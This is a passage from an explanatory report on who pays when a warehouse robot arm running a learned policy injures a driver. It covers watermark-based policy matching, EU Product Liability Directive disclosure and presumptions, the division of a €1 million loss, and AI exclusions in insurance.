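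An owner can set a stricter threshold. With π0.5 on single-arm tasks, the correct key's total score over 16 runs averaged 38.6, while only one wrong key in a thousand reached 11.8. Liu and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores and estimate that one wrong key in a million would reach 18.3, but this is an extrapolation from only 1,024 wrong keys. The estimate also applies only to wrong keys tested on a marked policy. The risk to an innocent operator is that the correct key seems to match an unmarked policy.

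Testing one robot against many owners' keys raises the chance of a false match. Amir and colleagues propose that regulators could compare a robot's movement with a database of certified policies. If the database held 100 keys and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false match, an unmarked robot would match at least one key 63 per cent of the time. If the chance were 0.1 per cent per key, it would match at least one about 10 per cent of the time.

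Even a correct match shows only where the policy came from. The licensed arm in variant A and the copied arm in variant C would both match, and so would an arm that fell because of a cracked joint. Liu and colleagues describe their guarantees as measured, not cryptographic, and warn against relying too heavily on the method in legal settings. A match is most useful as a reason to ask a court for access to the arm's computer, where a hash can identify an exact copy far more reliably.

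### Disclosure in European courts

Under Article 9 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a driver who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Medical records, the video and a photograph of the arm's label might be enough. The defendant can ask for evidence from the driver in return.

The recitals published by the Council of the European Union extend disclosure to documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying what it already holds. A court could therefore order the firm to turn raw logs into a timeline of the arm's last minute. It can also require the firm to make the evidence easy to understand, if the cost is proportionate.

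The court can order disclosure of trade secrets, but it must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can restrict who reads the documents or attends the hearing. The driver would probably get the test reports for the picking policy and the record of its updates. A request for all the weights would be harder to justify, since an expert could run the policy without taking a copy.

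The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the driver sues only the firm, Article 9 does not oblige the policy owner to produce its server records. Article 9 also covers only claims under the Directive, so a driver who sues the firm for negligence depends on national procedure. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are split over whether to bring back the AI liability rules that the Commission dropped in 2025.

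### When a court presumes a defect

The driver still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 provides several shortcuts. A court presumes that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court order;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

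An unlicensed copy does not trigger any of these presumptions, because copyright is not a safety rule. A missing log can trigger a presumption if the law required the product to be capable of logging. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require software-based safety systems to record data about their safety decisions. That rule would probably cover a policy that detects people and stops the arm, but it may not cover one that only picks cartons.

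The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A robot arm that suddenly swings away from its cartons and over the line on the floor is close to that, but one that hits somebody standing in its usual path is not, because it may have been working as designed.

Once the driver has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect. In technically complex cases, if proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the driver only has to show that it is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as one source of such difficulty, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI works. The defendant can dispute that proof is excessively difficult and can rebut every presumption.

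*AI poses new challenge for product liability* (2026), an article by the insurer Zurich, overstates the rule when it warns that a court may presume a defect if the defendant cannot explain how its AI works. An owner that hands over its tests and logs but cannot explain a network of three billion weights has not refused disclosure, and the driver must still show that a defect was likely. Zurich more plausibly expects disclosure to make these cases more expensive, and notes that member states have yet to issue guidance on how disclosure will work.

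None of the presumptions covers which policy was on the arm. If the owner denies that it was its policy, the driver has to prove that it was. Evidence from a hash or a watermark could then decide the case.

### Several companies, one injury

Under Article 12, when two or more companies are liable under the Directive for the same damage, the driver can collect the full amount from any of them. Many American states instead limit a defendant's liability to its own share in at least some cases. Under the Miami verdict, for instance, Tesla owed only 33 per cent of the compensation.

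A third party's contribution does not reduce what a liable company owes the driver. If a hacker exploits a security hole that made the arm defective, the manufacturer still owes full compensation. The same applies if the picking policy had a dangerous fault from the start and the warehouse firm made the injury worse by speeding up the arm. But the driver's own carelessness, such as stepping over a clearly marked line, could reduce or eliminate the award.

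Article 15 of the Directive prevents a company from using a contract to limit its liability to the injured person. A clause in the owner's licence that excludes claims by bystanders therefore has no effect on a claim under the Directive. The recitals also rule out national ceilings on compensation.

The driver has three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the identity of the company that can be held liable. If the firm hid the origin of a pirated policy, the time limit for suing the policy's owner might start much later than the one for suing the firm. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product first went on the market or into service. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, so if the firm speeds up an eight-year-old arm, it could face claims long after the original maker's liability has ended.

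### Dividing a loss of €1 million

Suppose the arm crushes the driver's hand and the total loss, including future earnings, is €1 million. A court holds both the warehouse firm and the policy owner liable and puts the owner's share at 40 per cent. The driver collects the whole sum from the firm.

If no contract term covered this, the firm could recover €400,000 from the owner. But the licence caps the owner's liability to the firm at €100,000, so the firm bears €900,000. The cap doesn't affect the driver, who has already received full compensation.

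The result can change if the driver collects from the owner instead. The owner pays €1 million, recovers the firm's 60 per cent share, and bears the remaining €400,000. If a cap only limits the firm's claims against the owner, it does not entitle the owner to reclaim more than the firm's share. To keep its own loss at €100,000, the owner needs an indemnity, a promise by the firm to reimburse it for anything above that.

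| Situation | Firm bears | Owner bears |
|---|---|---|
| No cap or indemnity | €600,000 | €400,000 |
| €100,000 cap, and the driver collects from the firm | €900,000 | €100,000 |
| €100,000 cap, and the driver collects from the owner | €600,000 | €400,000 |
| The firm indemnifies the owner in full | €1,000,000 | €0 |
| The firm is insolvent and pays 5% of its debts; no indemnity | €30,000 | €970,000 |
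| The firm is insolvent and pays 5% of its debts; full indemnity | €50,000 | €950,000 |

The driver receives €1 million in every row. Compared with having no contract term, a full indemnity saves the owner €400,000 if the firm is solvent but only €20,000 if the firm is insolvent. An owner that relies on indemnities should therefore ask customers for proof of insurance.

The driver bears the risk of the firm's insolvency if the owner is not liable, for instance because the owner successfully argues in variant C that it never placed the eleventh copy on the market. The driver would then get €50,000 from the insolvent firm. The Directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such victims but does not require it.

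National law also affects whether a cap holds. Courts may refuse to enforce one that a company put in its standard terms or that covers gross negligence. The Directive itself protects a waiver of recourse if the policy's maker was a small enterprise when it put the software on the market. A manufacturer that built the software into its product and agreed to such a waiver cannot pass the loss back, so a firm that counts as the manufacturer of its installation could bear the full €1 million. Larger policy owners have to rely on ordinary contract law.

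If a customer licensed to run a policy on ten robot arms also runs it on an eleventh, the licence may not settle who pays for an accident with that arm. An indemnity for "licensed use" probably would not cover the accident, while one for "any use of the policy by the customer" would. Neither would bind someone who obtained a stolen copy.

### What ordinary insurance covers

The firm would normally claim on its general liability insurance. Allianz's *Cyber als elementares Geschäftsrisiko*, an information sheet for business customers in Germany, says that a company's liability insurance mainly covers injury to third parties and damage to their property. The driver's claim is of this kind, whether the arm was running a robot policy or a fixed program.

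Cyber insurance may be of little use, even if software caused the accident. Zurich's *Cyber security and liability policy* for the UK excludes bodily injury, damage to physical property and the failure of the insured's products to work as intended. It also excludes claims over trade secrets, with a narrow exception for accidental disclosure, so it would probably not pay if the robot policy's owner sued the firm over the imitation copy in variant D.

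Zurich's wording specifically excludes the knowing use of illegal or unlicensed software that infringes copyright or breaks software protection laws. The exclusion would apply to the firm in variant C, which knew what it was doing. It would not apply to a firm that an integrator had deceived, until that firm learned the truth. Retuning a licensed package, as in variant B, is not obviously "unlicensed" use, although it might become so if the licence ended automatically when the firm changed the robot policy. The same document also excludes bodily injury, so the software exclusion matters more for the owner's copyright claim than for the driver's injury claim.

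The cyber policy also excludes liability that the insured takes on by contract, unless it would have been liable anyway. In the case of the €1 million loss, a clause of this kind would exclude the €400,000 the firm owes only because of the indemnity, but not its own €600,000 share. General liability policies in the United States often make an exception to this exclusion for business contracts in which the insured takes on another company's liability for injuries. A firm should check that its policy has such an exception before it signs a licence with an indemnity.

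### Exclusions for AI

American insurers can now exclude some AI risks from general liability insurance by adding standard endorsements, which are short documents that change a policy. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) is an endorsement for product liability insurance, the kind an integrator or the owner of a robot policy would carry. It excludes bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. A companion endorsement applies to general liability policies like the warehouse firm's. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big I, describes that companion endorsement as optional.

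It is uncertain whether a robot policy counts as "generative". The Insurance Services Office defines the term as a learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", and gives text, images, audio, video and code as examples. An insurer could argue that a motor command is a response to an image, and that a VLA turns random numbers into commands much as an image generator turns them into pictures. The firm could reply that every listed example is something people read, watch, hear or run on a computer. Courts usually interpret an unclear exclusion in the customer's favour, so the firm has a reasonable case, but it would be safer to get the insurer's answer in writing before an accident.

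If the exclusion applies, it may remove cover for more than the share of the loss caused by AI. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a broker's alert about the general liability form, cautions that the exclusion may apply even when AI was only one factor in a loss. The firm could then lose cover for an accident caused partly by the robot's policy and partly by a missing fence.

Some insurance wordings leave less room for argument. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to the Lloyd's Market Association, gives a specimen definition of AI that includes systems whose outputs can influence physical environments. A robot's picking policy clearly fits that definition. The presentation also reproduces an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI, including products that incorporate it.

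In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced an absolute AI exclusion for insurance that protects directors, professional advisers and managers of employee benefits, so it would not normally affect the driver's injury claim. It could matter if shareholders sued the warehouse's directors over the accident, or if the firm sued its integrator for bad professional advice. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), customers may have the most influence over how widely such exclusions spread, through what they buy and negotiate at renewal.

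PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked US states for permission to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and that the states approved more than 80 per cent of the requests. Insurers do not have to use an exclusion once it is approved, so this figure does not show how many customers have one in their policies.

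### Insurance for robots

Other insurers now sell cover specifically for robots. Yicai Global's *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market* names Ping An, CPIC and PICC among the Chinese companies that launched such products in late 2025. The Hangzhou government's *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* (2025) describes PICC's policy, which covers injuries the robot causes to third parties and damage to the robot from causes including falls, cybersecurity incidents and "abnormal operations". A retuned arm's behaviour might count as "abnormal operations", but the insurer could object that the customer caused it.

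(Re)in Asia's *Zurich, YAS partner on embedded insurance for commercial robots* (2026) reports a similar product for companies that use robots in logistics and other industries, covering repairs and liability to third parties. A warehouse with this insurance still needs to coordinate it with its other cover. In Insurance Business' *Insurance wordings weren't built for robots that think for themselves*, Andrew Hill of the broker WTW says autonomous robots can involve cyber, professional, property and general liability cover, and advises brokers to start with the triggers and exclusions in each wording.

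Insurers also depend on what customers tell them. Hopkins suggests asking applicants who checks an AI system's output, whether the output raises licensing issues, and how their contracts divide the risk. If the firm declares ten licensed robot arms and runs eleven, the insurer may be able to reduce or refuse payment for an accident with the eleventh, depending on national law and on whether the firm lied or made a mistake.

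A new insurance arrangement would make such a gap easier to find. The robot company QuikBot and its partner EFGH tie cover to each recorded action, such as entering a building or completing a task, according to Computer Weekly's *QuikBot and EFGH bring real-time insurance to physical AI*. The record could help an injured person as well as the insurer, if someone independent of the deployer keeps it. An unlicensed arm that the deployer never connected to the system would have no record or cover.
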